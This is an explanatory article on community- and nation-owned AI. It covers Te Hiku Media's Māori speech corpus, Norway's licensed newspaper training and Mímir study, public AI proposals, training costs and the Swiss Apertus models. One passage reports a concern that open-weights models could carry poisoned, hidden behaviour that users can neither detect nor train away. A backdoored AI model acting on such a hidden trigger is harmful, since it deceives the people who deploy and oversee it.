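# National and community-owned AI: datasets, models and shared control

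## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

National and community-owned AI is the idea that nations, cultures and organisations should each hold the data and models behind the AI they use, and set their own rules for both, instead of buying access from a few large companies. Many supporters also want these separate systems to work together as a shared intelligence that no single person or company controls. They expect this to give people more power than they would have if a few firms ran the technology. Ministers, chip makers, start-up founders, civil-society groups and Indigenous organisations have argued for parts of this idea, often with different owners in mind.

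The proposal contains four claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others:

- Communities should own data. For this to work, a community has to gather enough material to train on, and keep a say over it afterwards.
- Communities should own models. Here the trouble is quality and cost, since members will not use a model much worse than one they can rent.
- The models should work as a shared intelligence. That requires a way of combining them that beats what each can do alone and puts nobody in charge.
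- All this empowers people. It could turn out false even if everything above came true, for instance if the new owner were a government that its citizens have reason to fear.

One of the claims can easily be true without the others. For example, a language board may own an excellent archive of recordings but still rent every model its members use, and a ministry may own a model that benefits nobody.

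### Data, weights and the machines underneath

A training dataset is the collection of text, speech, images or records from which a model learns. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that lets whoever has them run the model and alter it. The weights are much smaller than the dataset. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, said in a 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque and Slow Ventures’ Sam Lessin Debate Investing*, that training on 100,000 gigabytes of images produced a 2-gigabyte file. A file that small fits on a phone. Recovering the images from the file is very hard, so a country can have a model's weights without knowing what data the model was trained on.

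That is common with open weights, meaning weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, whether or not the training data are published too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, from late 2024, Mostaque complained that no outsider knew what was inside the most downloaded models of the day, the Chinese Qwen family, although they performed very well. He worried about poisoning, in which someone plants a hidden behaviour during training. On his reading of research from the AI company Anthropic, later users could neither detect that behaviour nor train it away.

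Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a language model starts with random weights and processes a vast body of text, predicting each next word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the weights are adjusted to make the right answers slightly more probable. Repeating this many times produces a general-purpose base model. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions or conversations in Welsh, at a fraction of the cost. A community that says it has "its own model" may therefore have pretrained one from scratch or fine-tuned somebody else's, in which case the model retains much of what the original developer put in.

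Both stages use compute, which is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. The No Priors episode *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI* (2023) puts the main training run of the original Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or about seventeen years on a single chip, and describes this as fairly small compared with what language models need. Compute is part of the AI stack, the layers an AI service depends on: energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. Whoever owns one layer may still have to rent all the others.

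An AI commons is data, models or compute that a defined community manages under rules its members can change. It is often confused with open access, where nobody can exclude anybody. A pasture where the villagers agree how many sheep each household may graze is a commons, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew her principles for shared resources from long-lasting arrangements of that kind. Model weights on a public download page are open access, because the publisher cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, whatever the licence says.

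### Mostaque's version

Mostaque has argued for all four claims together over several years. His statements are good evidence of what the proposal is but weak evidence that it works, because he had his own ventures to promote throughout. Critics also accused him of exaggerating claims and affiliations, as even a sympathetic host, Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution, noted in 2023.

In February 2023, on No Priors, he asked who was building "the Japan model, or the India model", and answered that Stability AI was. The company would train big models for nations and the largest corporations, inside their own data centres, and the customers would control the resulting models. In the same conversation, he speculated about the shared intelligence, asking whether the route to artificial general intelligence was to bring together "millions of models that reflect the diversity of humanity" rather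 than build one big model. Users had trained hundreds of variants of Stable Diffusion, and he said that combining them had yielded abilities such as drawing perfect faces and fingers. He acknowledged that combining small models might not be safe.

By then he had tried shared control and given it up. He said Stability AI began as an attempt to coordinate online communities around a common good, but after about a week he decided this was unworkable and turned to commercial open-source software.

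Over the following years, the intended owner kept changing. According to a third-party summary of the November 2023 Moonshots broadcast *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI*, he planned to hand nationally owned models to the citizens of each country, though the wording is the summariser's. South Africa Today reported that he wanted a supercomputer in every country, with fully open datasets and with nations in control of their own data. Those last two aims are in tension, because a nation that publishes a dataset for everyone gives up most of its power to decide who uses it.

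In Moonshots (2024) he compared intelligence to electricity and clean water, as something that becomes available to everyone. In a written interview with The Sequence, after he had left Stability AI, he imagined every nation's healthcare system having open models and datasets. He thought a model for Bulgarian cancer research, for example, would do more for Bulgarian hospitals than a general American one. By late 2024 he was describing to The Cognitive Revolution a world in which everyone has AIs that represent them as individuals and at the level of community, country and society. His next venture, the Intelligent Internet, was to supply the design. He said there that the aim was to increase the agency of individuals, communities and societies, so that people can achieve what they want without getting in the way of others.

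His account of who would build the models narrowed in the meantime. In 2023 he said that Stability AI had more compute available than Microsoft or Google and that private companies could not keep up with it. In The Sequence he expected a few large players to provide base models as infrastructure and many other people to tune them, because training a whole model across scattered machines would always lag behind a central cluster. This is a considerable retreat on ownership, since most communities would own only a fine-tuned version of a base model that somebody else had chosen how to build. He still seems critical of the large players. According to a machine-made summary by CEO Interviews, in July 2026 he criticised a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI and warned of the risks of everyone relying on the same few models.

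The meaning of "brought together" has varied too. The Stable Diffusion example involved merging variants of one model. On No Priors he also pointed to Cicero, a Meta system that played the board game Diplomacy against people and, by his description, combined eight language models. In the later interview he spoke of local medical systems feeding a collective store of knowledge about cancer. These arrangements place different demands on the owners. Merging generally works only for models that descend from a common base. Models that talk to each other need little more than an agreed message format. A common store needs someone to decide what goes into it, and whoever does that begins to look like a controller.

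### The state, the public and the people

Other groups have also called for national AI, but for reasons of economic competition and security, and with the government as owner. Sovereign AI is AI over which a state can make its own decisions to some degree, even if the state is not self-sufficient. A week after Mostaque's interview on No Priors, a senior executive of the telecoms company BT told British MPs that the country urgently needed its own large language model so that its firms could compete with Chinese and American rivals, according to Lewis Silkin's *Could UK build a national large language AI model to power tools* (2023). By November 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) could cite an Italian supercomputer for a state language model, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon model, and $1.2 billion that India had earmarked for AI. Suppliers have encouraged the trend. Jensen Huang, head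 of the chip maker Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai that each country must own its "national intelligence", Zawya reported.

Public AI means AI that is publicly accessible, serves a public purpose and answers to the public. *Public* in this sense is broader than *state*. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that worked on the definition in open meetings, credits the phrase to an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, "Build AI by the People, for the People". An early paper, *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), responds to the concern that a few private firms operate nearly all the powerful consumer systems, mostly on privately owned computing infrastructure. The Network's white paper sets three conditions. Everyone must have access, free or at cost. The public must have ultimate control over development and take part in planning it. The funding must keep the resulting goods permanently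 public, so that no private owner can restrict access to them later. The Network considers "open source AI" too loose a label, because it doesn't specify who decides how a system develops, and companies can adopt it while keeping their market power. That criticism applies to a fair amount of what Mostaque says.

Members of this camp disagree about how much the public should own. The Network's aims include public utilities that run every layer from the chips upwards. In *White Paper on Public AI*, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) advise against attempting the whole stack. They would coordinate public compute, datasets under commons-based governance and fully open-source models. They place each project on a "gradient of publicness", from fully private to fully public, according to its attributes, functions and control. Their version is less fully public, but a government might be able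 to fund it in the near term.

Indigenous data sovereignty is an Indigenous people's claim to decide how others collect and use data about them or from them. The idea predates the boom in language models, and the CARE principles turn it into a code of practice. The data's owner is a people, which may have no state of its own and may have good reason to distrust the state that holds its records. The claim includes a right to refuse collection or use, which advocates of openness seldom discuss.

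### One corpus, several owners

A language corpus shows how far these positions differ. Suppose someone assembles a thousand hours of transcribed speech in Northern Sámi, a language of the Indigenous Sámi people that is spoken in Norway, Sweden and Finland. Public broadcasters made some of the recordings, university linguists made others, and families gave the rest.

Sovereign AI would assign the corpus to a state, but three states could claim it. If each claimed what its own institutions recorded, the result would be three smaller collections, each less useful for training. A state may also have priorities other than a minority language. In an article about the Indian government's hints that it would build AI on data from its Aadhaar identity system, Coda Story quotes a critic who sees a push to make Hindi the national language at the expense of regional ones.

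A public AI body, perhaps a national library, would hold the recordings in trust, offer the resulting tools free or at cost, and forbid anyone from taking exclusive control of them. Sámi speakers would have a say in its decisions as members of the public, like everyone else, but they are a tiny minority in each of the three countries.

Under Indigenous data sovereignty, a Sámi body, such as an elected Sámi parliament, would have authority over the recordings, including those made by outsiders. It could approve a speech-recognition project, refuse an advertising company, and keep some family recordings out of all training even if the model performed worse as a result. This leaves open which body speaks for the Sámi people and what happens to a family that disagrees with it.

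Mostaque's fully open dataset would let Sámi programmers start work immediately, but it would also let any company in the world use the data without asking. All of these camps would object if a single foreign firm held the only copy, but they disagree about who is entitled to refuse requests to use the data.

### What "control" can mean

People disagree partly because "ownership" can refer to at least four powers. The first is legal title, which a court would recognise. The second is physical possession, which belongs to whoever has the file on their own machines. The third is the right to set rules on who may use the data or the model, for what, and what the model should refuse. The fourth is the ability to switch the model off, which somebody has regardless of the written terms. The table shows who typically holds each power when a community uses a model in one of four ways.

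| Arrangement | Legal title | Possession | Rules | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a model over the internet | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, within the contract | Vendor |
| Own weights in a foreign data centre | Community | Data-centre company | Community, within the company's terms | Either |
| Downloaded open weights on own machines | Developer, who grants a licence | Community, and everyone else with a copy | Licence on paper, community in practice | Community, for its own copy only |
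| Own weights on own machines | Community | Community | Community, within the law | Community, and whoever supplies the power |

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2026) that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk and that a country must "fully control" it, from the data centres and chips to the models. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own infrastructure, so he has a commercial interest in this view. His proposal would mainly give the customer possession of the system and the power to switch it off, but the customer may still have only a licence to the model's weights.

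Mostaque's main concern is that a vendor can cut off access to its model. In The Singju Post's *The Last Economy* (2025), an interview transcript, he says that in 2022 OpenAI barred Ukrainians and Ukrainian content from its image generator DALL-E for six months and that nobody knows why. This is a competitor's account, and he offers no evidence for it in the interview, but any vendor in the table's first row could do the same. His response was Stable Diffusion, which anyone with the file can run on a laptop without permission. For the same reason, a Sámi parliament that published its model this way could not stop a stranger from using it to fake an elder's voice.

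## How a nation or community builds and controls a dataset

To keep control of its data, a community needs a say at every step from an old recording to a trained model. These steps include finding the material, getting permission to use it, digitising, cleaning, documenting and storing it, deciding who gets access, and responding when a contributor wants material back. Different people tend to make these decisions, and a bad early decision is hard to undo.

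Two very different organisations have been through most of this sequence. Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The National Library of Norway, a state institution, holds nearly everything ever printed in Norwegian.

### From the shelf to the training set

Neither the National Library of Norway nor Te Hiku started its collection with AI in mind. Norwegian publishers must by law deposit copies of what they publish. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the library has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and around 85% of the country's newspapers from these deposits. According to Finansavisen's *Nasjonalbiblioteket lager språkmodeller for norske forhold* (2025), the scanning took twenty years, used machines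 that turn the pages with air and robot arms, and was meant to let Norwegians read the collection. Te Hiku's archive came from its broadcasting. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists 50 VHS tapes, 600 digital video tapes, hundreds of cassettes and 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio gathered since November 2014.

Collections like these reflect the priorities of whoever made them. The National Library of Norway's *Freely available documents from Norwegian state institutions (Målfrid 2026)* (2026) is an open corpus of about 2.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from 720 state web domains. Only about 3.1 million of those tokens, or one in 840, are in Sámi languages. The state writes very little in these languages, so the corpus would contain little Sámi text even if nobody chose to leave it out.

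Permission can be hard to get because a single item may involve an author, a publisher, a speaker and the people being discussed. Some dataset builders don't ask for it. Digi.no's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* reported that researchers found books by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a dataset that Meta and others used to train language models. One publisher hadn't known that Books3 contained 21 of its titles by a single novelist.

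The people who clean a dataset decide what counts as good language. At Te Hiku, language specialists transcribe and approve each recording before it enters a training or test set. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) explains that these specialists can remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that is not meant for everyone. Software had misread some of the Norwegian team's scanned pages, and some articles were behind paywalls, so the team made separate agreements with broadcasters and newspaper groups to get usable text.

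Documentation records where each item came from and on what terms. Without it, owners can't check whether a model used their data, and developers can't tell what is in the dataset. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) gives the example of the LAION dataset, which was used to train many image generators and turned out to include links to illegal material.

Whoever stores the data usually also controls access to it. Tarkowski and Warso contrast Common Voice, which publishes voice recordings openly, with UK Biobank, which shares health data only with approved researchers. Restricted access can fail if an approved user leaks a copy. It can also fail if the organization controlling access has no staff to answer requests, because then even the community's own members cannot get the data.

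### Te Hiku Media's speech corpus

By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. A speech recogniser could transcribe them, but training one requires labelled speech (audio paired with the correct text), and very little existed in Māori.

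Te Hiku first asked elders to come to the station and read phrases aloud. In NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Keoni Mahelona, one of the project's leaders, says that this didn't scale and that they also needed children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. The team then held a competition among Māori community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, and Te Hiku collected about 310 hours of labelled speech. In *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022), a contributor who recorded 4,000 phrases says the station promised to act as guardian of the audio, which speakers would still own.

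Te Hiku Media collects speech through its app, *Kōrero Māori*, and places every recording under the Kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and the licence allows Te Hiku to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. Te Hiku has turned away technology companies that wanted to buy them. A competitor could also get the same data indirectly by feeding audio through Te Hiku's transcription service and training on the results, so the terms of the service forbid anyone to build Māori datasets or language models with it.

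Te Hiku has used the corpus to build a useful tool. As its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10%. A newer model design accounts for some of the improvement. Te Hiku measured the error on a test set it made itself, so the figures are better evidence of progress than of how the tool compares with other systems. The Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science* gives an accuracy of 92% and says the tool outperforms those of large technology companies, but it takes both claims from a magazine.

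Te Hiku's language specialists held back one new version of the model, although it fixed the fault it was meant to fix and lowered the error rate, because it had begun to turn some words spoken with a Far North pronunciation into gibberish. Native speakers there often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, although the spelling stays the same. The team suspected 930 hours of English audio that it had recently added. It corrected the fault with about 90 hours of regional speech from the public campaign and more than 500 hours of synthetic recordings that mix Māori and English.

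### CARE and the case for openness

Te Hiku's practice is close to the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published in 2019. *Collective benefit* means that the people the data come from should gain from their use. *Authority to control* is the people's right to govern those data, including how others describe and share them. *Responsibility* means that anyone who works with the data must show how the work supports the people. *Ethics* means that the people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern, from collection to any later reuse.

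The Alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, an older set of principles under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two are partly compatible. For example, an archive can publish a catalogue of its recordings so that anyone can find out what exists, and still require permission to listen.

A community can't release a dataset under an open licence and keep full control of it, because control includes the right to refuse particular uses. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) notes that open-source AI standards call for the removal of use restrictions. A licence that forbids surveillance or advertising therefore doesn't meet the definition of open source.

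There are still serious reasons to share a dataset openly, since a language with few speakers may need every volunteer it can get, and the guardian may be wrong about what is good for the language. But Tarkowski and Warso describe a "Paradox of Open", where freely shared resources can either weaken concentrated power or strengthen it, because the companies with the most compute can do the most with a free dataset. They recommend sharing as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions. That recommendation doesn't settle who decides which restrictions are necessary, a decision CARE gives to the people concerned.

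### Libraries, trusts, cooperatives and licences

A community that wants restrictions also needs an institution to apply them. The main options differ in who makes decisions and what an unhappy contributor can do.

| Form | Who decides on use | What a contributor can do | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or library collection | Officials, under statute | Lobby, vote, opt out where the law allows | Money or political interest runs out |
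| Data trust | A trustee with legal duties to the members | Take the trustee to court | Members disagree about what benefits them |
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Vote, stand for the board, leave | Few people vote, or a majority sells what a minority wants to keep |
| Community licence | The guardian organisation | Appeal to the guardian | Enforcement is expensive |
| Open licence | Nobody, after release | Nothing | The largest companies may gain the most |

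In a data trust, the trustee must act in the members' interests even if the members don't monitor its decisions. That suits medical records, or an archive whose speakers are very old. But the trustee needs an income, and the obvious source is selling access to the data. Someone also has to appoint the trustee, so a trust doesn't settle who represents the community.

A data cooperative gives each member a vote, which is close to Ostrom's idea that the users of a shared resource should make its rules. A cooperative works best when its members have similar stakes. If anyone can join, people who care only about the payout can join and vote to sell the data. Tarkowski recommends both trusts and cooperatives as ways to share data that can't be fully open, but so far they seem more common in policy papers than in the training of language models.

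A community licence costs little to write, but it only works if the guardian can find whoever breaks it and afford to sue them. For Te Hiku, keeping the files on machines it controls is probably better protection than any licence wording.

### What copyrighted text added in Norway

Unlike Te Hiku, Norway's national library had an enormous collection but no clear right to train public models on the part still in copyright. In late 2023, authors' and publishers' organisations complained to the government and demanded payment for any such use. The culture ministry asked the library to find out how much the material was worth, and the library set up a study called Mímir with two universities.

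De la Rosa and colleagues built a base dataset of 40 billion words and an extended dataset of 82 billion words, which added the books and newspapers that publishers control. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each. Both models got the same amount of training, about three passes through the base set and two through the extended set. The team compared them on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including answering questions and summarising. Counting further variants, they trained 17 models, which took 270,000 chip-hours.

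The extended model scored 6.73% higher than the base model on average. To see which material was responsible, the team gave the base model additional training on one kind of text at a time:

| Material added | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Novels made the model's writing more varied, but little in the benchmark rewarded variety. Publishers supplied only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words in the extended set, because the team also added more foreign-language text to keep the proportions between languages steady. The models in the table also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model they are compared with, so some of their gain may come from the extra training.

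The benefit almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing open-weights model, instead of from random weights. The team suggests that either Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that more made little difference, or its undisclosed training data already contained similar material. A country that starts from someone else's model to save money may therefore gain much less from its national archive than a from-scratch experiment suggests.

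The team had meant to publish the base models, since existing agreements allowed the library to share the texts they were trained on. After seeing the study's results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements. The team removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words or 2.5% of the base set, and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. Withdrawing a single newspaper is therefore unlikely to damage the model, so its owner has little bargaining power unless many owners act together.

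### A national programme and its annual budget

The publishers then acted together through Kopinor, an organisation that licenses works and collects fees for authors and publishers, which signed an agreement with the National Library of Norway in December 2025. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner a year, roughly €4 million, to train on newspaper text. The articles must be at least a year old, according to the library's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). The library chooses which publications go into each model but may not pass the corpus to third parties. Publishers keep their rights in the corpus but get no ownership of the models.

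The agreement also sets the terms on which the National Library of Norway releases its models. Users may not deliberately recreate the training texts or build a service whose main purpose is to replace the newspapers. The library acknowledges that these restrictions mean its licence isn't open source by the standard definition. Both the library and a Māori radio station restrict use to protect the people who supplied the data.

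The resulting models are called Borealis. In May, the National Library of Norway (2026) announced a family built on Google's Gemma 3. In August, the library launched models that used licensed newspapers in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. When a model starts from existing weights, the original developer's licence also binds users, according to the library's *FAQ on the model license* (2026).

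Mímir's result with Mistral is in tension with this. If it holds for Gemma too, adding the newspapers may barely improve benchmark scores, although the library predicts much better performance in its annual report. The library could be right, because Mímir tested only one starting model, which is now rather old. Another reason to pay, regardless of scores, is that a public body should not train on text it has no right to use.

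Several bodies govern the programme. The culture ministry sets the library's goals each year in a letter, *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026). In its first proposal to fund national language models, the government offered 20 million kroner to the library and another 20 million for computing at the state company Sigma2, according to BOK365's *Statsbudsjettet*. Parliament approves the money, and Kopinor negotiates for the rightsholders.

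The programme is most vulnerable at that last step. The library and Kopinor have also negotiated an agreement on books, but Kopinor complains in *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) that the government's 2027 budget proposal contained no money for it, though the newspaper funding continues. Parliament could still change this when it votes, on 7 December according to MojaNorwegia's *2027 m. biudžetas* (2026). Kopinor and its co-signatories say that books would undoubtedly make the models much better. Mímir's results support this only modestly, since newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain. Their better argument is that long, coherent texts teach things the benchmark didn't test.

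France has taken a cheaper route by using texts that are out of copyright. Its ArGiMi programme, which began in January 2025, is a consortium of the national library, the national audiovisual institute, a university and three companies, including the model developer Mistral AI. The library supplies out-of-copyright French texts, which have been used to train an open model with 24 billion weights, according to Solym (2026), in *Oxford ouvre les trésors de la Bodleian à l’entraînement d’OpenAI*. These texts can be used without payment or permission, but they don't include most modern French.

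Solym contrasts this with Oxford's Bodleian Library, which had shared 125,000 images of old dissertations with OpenAI by June 2025. Internal minutes obtained by the Guardian show that OpenAI added the scans to its training data, which the university's public announcement hadn't mentioned. Oxford replies that the amount was modest, the texts were out of copyright and OpenAI has no exclusive rights. Unlike the French agreement, Oxford's didn't require the results to be open.

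### Copying, and why withdrawal comes too late

Under all of these arrangements, anyone who receives a dataset can copy it, and the owner can't see or recall the copies. Writers whose books were in Books3 had a legal right to refuse, but it didn't protect them because nobody asked their permission. An owner can keep the files and let others train models on them in place, but this takes extra engineering, and what a model learns from the data still leaves with it.

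Withdrawing a document from a trained model is harder still. Training on a document slightly changes a great many weights, which other documents also change, so the model contains no separate record of it to delete. The only certain way to remove it is to take it out of the dataset and train again from the beginning. For one of Mímir's from-scratch models, that would take about 50,000 chip-hours, however short the document was. Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the weights until the model stops reproducing the unwanted material. However, it is difficult to prove that the document's influence is gone, and later training can sometimes bring the material back. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

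Under Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement*, Norway's national library can put digitised books online. Kopinor can have a title withdrawn if a rightsholder asks, and readers can then no longer open it there. Under the newspaper agreement, by contrast, a publisher can opt out at any time, but only from future training. Every three months, the library must also delete from the corpus any articles that rightsholders list as defamatory, private or otherwise unsuitable. Models the library has already released stay in circulation despite these deletions, even if the whole agreement ends.

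This seems a fair way to write such a contract, since a promise of complete removal would be false. But it means contributors effectively have to decide before training starts. A community that wants later withdrawals to have an effect could promise to leave the material out of the next version of the model and set a date for retiring the old version on its own servers.

### Who can consent for a people

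Norwegian law allows extended collective licensing, in which an agreement with a representative organisation also covers rightsholders who never joined it, provided that a public office has approved the organisation and individuals can opt out. The consent this provides is fairly limited. De la Rosa and colleagues write that they worked with the consent of Norwegian rightsholders, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that content creators had not consented. Both statements can be true, because organisations agreed and most individual writers weren't asked. The people the newspapers wrote about are not parties to the agreement.

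This model doesn't transfer easily to a people. Kopinor can pay the owner of an article, but a traditional story or a way of speaking belongs to many people at once, and there may be no agreed list of who they are. A better rule is to require permission from both the speaker, for the use of their voice, and the community, for the use of what it holds in common. Te Hiku's arrangement comes close to this for new recordings, since speakers own their audio and the station guards its use. Old recordings are more difficult because someone the station interviewed in the 1990s agreed to be on the radio and can't have been thinking about speech recognition.

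Rules based on location can overlook members who have moved away. The National Library of Norway's online bookshelf is open only to people with a Norwegian IP address, according to Kopinor, so a Norwegian living in Spain cannot use it. A community that gives votes by residence likewise excludes Māori in Australia or Sámi families who have moved to a capital city. If it gives votes by descent instead, someone has to decide who counts as a descendant, which brings old disputes about membership into decisions about data.

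Opting out helps dissenters less than it appears to. Suppose a Sámi family withdraws its recordings from a speech project. The model will still learn the family's dialect from the neighbours' recordings, and an insurer can still use it to recognise that dialect on the telephone. No individual refusal can prevent that use, which is the strongest reason to give a community authority over its data as a whole. But the same authority can hurt a minority who want the project. If the community's council rejects it, a hard-of-hearing member who wanted subtitles in her own language goes without. Mass withdrawal can also hurt those who stay. In Norway, the library can renegotiate or end the newspaper agreement if so many publishers leave that the remaining text is no longer representative, and the publishers who stayed would then risk losing their payment.

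Communities also overlap. Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the Far North, but people from all over New Zealand gave it recordings, and its tool transcribes a language that all Māori share. When the specialists delayed a release over Far North pronunciation, speakers elsewhere also had to wait, though they had no vote. The delay did no great harm, but the stakes would be higher if a company offered to put the model in every New Zealand phone. Five tribes could hardly consent to that for all the others.

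## How the dataset becomes a model, and how good the model is

A community with permission to use its data can train a model from scratch, continue training a model whose weights somebody else has published, or give an unmodified model local documents to consult. Training from scratch costs by far the most and gives the owner the most control. It doesn't necessarily give members a better model, and in most comparisons so far a general model from a large company has done better, even on local questions.

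### Three routes to a local model

To train from scratch, a team usually needs trillions of tokens, thousands of chips and some engineers who have done it before. Training from scratch lets the team choose every document, set the balance between languages and design the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer matters for small languages because one designed around English tends to split their words into many fragments, making each answer slower and more expensive. The model contains no foreign weights, though most teams still borrow tools. The Swiss team that built the Apertus models, for example, extended Nvidia's training software and used a public collection of web text (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

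Continued pretraining starts from open weights and trains the model further to predict the next word in local text. Fine-tuning on sample conversations usually follows. The cost depends mainly on the amount of local text, which is small for most languages. The new owner can improve the model's writing and its answers about the region, but inherits the original tokenizer and licence terms, along with whatever the first developer put in or left out. Training on too much local text can damage abilities the model already had, so teams usually mix in some general text.

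The third route is retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. Software splits the local documents into passages and computes a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each one. When someone asks a question, the software does the same for the question, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model with the question. The model then uses them to write an answer. Owners can keep a document out of all later answers by deleting it, which is impossible once a model has trained on it. But retrieval can't make a model fluent in a language it writes badly, and the quality of the answer depends on the search finding the right passages. When the Zurich agency Liip tested a search tool for the city's residents, the tool gave an inaccurate population figure, partly because the software hadn't picked the most recent source, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Das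 Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*.

| Route | What the owner needs | Typical cost | What the owner controls | What comes from the original developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Trillions of tokens, thousands of chips, an experienced team | Millions of dollars for a large model | Data, design, weights and licence | Nothing, apart from borrowed tools |
| Continued training | Open weights and billions of local tokens | Tens of thousands of dollars upwards | The added data and the new weights | Most of the knowledge, the tokenizer, hidden flaws, licence terms |
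| Retrieval | Local documents and search software | No training, only running costs | The documents and who may see them | The entire model |

### What the training costs

Researchers estimate the compute for a training run with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens the model trains on. To predict the next token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per weight, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

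The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The team used up to 4,096 chips at once. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for recent hardware, the run would take about 45 days without interruptions. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $9 million, not counting salaries, experiments and failed runs.

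Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about eighty times as many as for Apertus, which came out two months later. The estimate relies partly on xAI's remarks about how much it had scaled up training. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the parameter and token counts that the rule requires for newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the present gap is unknown, though it is probably wider.

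Because the rule multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training text, small projects need far less compute. The Norwegian Mímir models had a tenth of Apertus's parameters and were trained on roughly a hundredth as much text, so each took about a thousandth of the compute. Continuing the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of local text would take 2.1 × 10²² operations, or one three-hundredth of the Apertus run.

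In *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026), the founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, says the company trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. At the assumed price, that would buy about 3% of the chip time Apertus needed. He sells the model, so he has reason to stress its low cost, but the figure is plausible for a smaller model or one that starts from existing weights.

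### Apertus and the price of full openness

Apertus is the clearest case of a public body training a model from scratch. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre on its Alps machine in Lugano. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training text covers 1,811 languages, including Romansh, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. By some estimates, the usual non-English share is closer to 10%.

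The team released the weights, the code and scripts for rebuilding the training data under a permissive licence. It used only openly available text. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and the team removed the pages of sites that had opted out as of January 2025, even from older web collections. To stop the model from reproducing texts word for word, the team used a method called the Goldfish objective, which skips scattered tokens when calculating the model's errors, so the model is never trained to complete a whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented verbatim recall even of texts the model had been trained on 128 times.

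They also reported that Apertus did better than any other fully open model on multilingual benchmarks. Fairly few models are fully open, since most developers who publish weights keep their data secret. Users instead compared Apertus with ChatGPT, and within weeks some called it unusable. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products with Apertus, told SWI swissinfo.ch that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

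Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It handles images and audio and accepts up to 262,144 tokens at a time, four times as many as before, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for sensitive documents and for translation between Switzerland's four national languages. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government papers, mainly for its migration office, and the news site Bajour runs it in its Basel newsroom to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. These users need confidentiality and support for several languages more than they need the most capable model.

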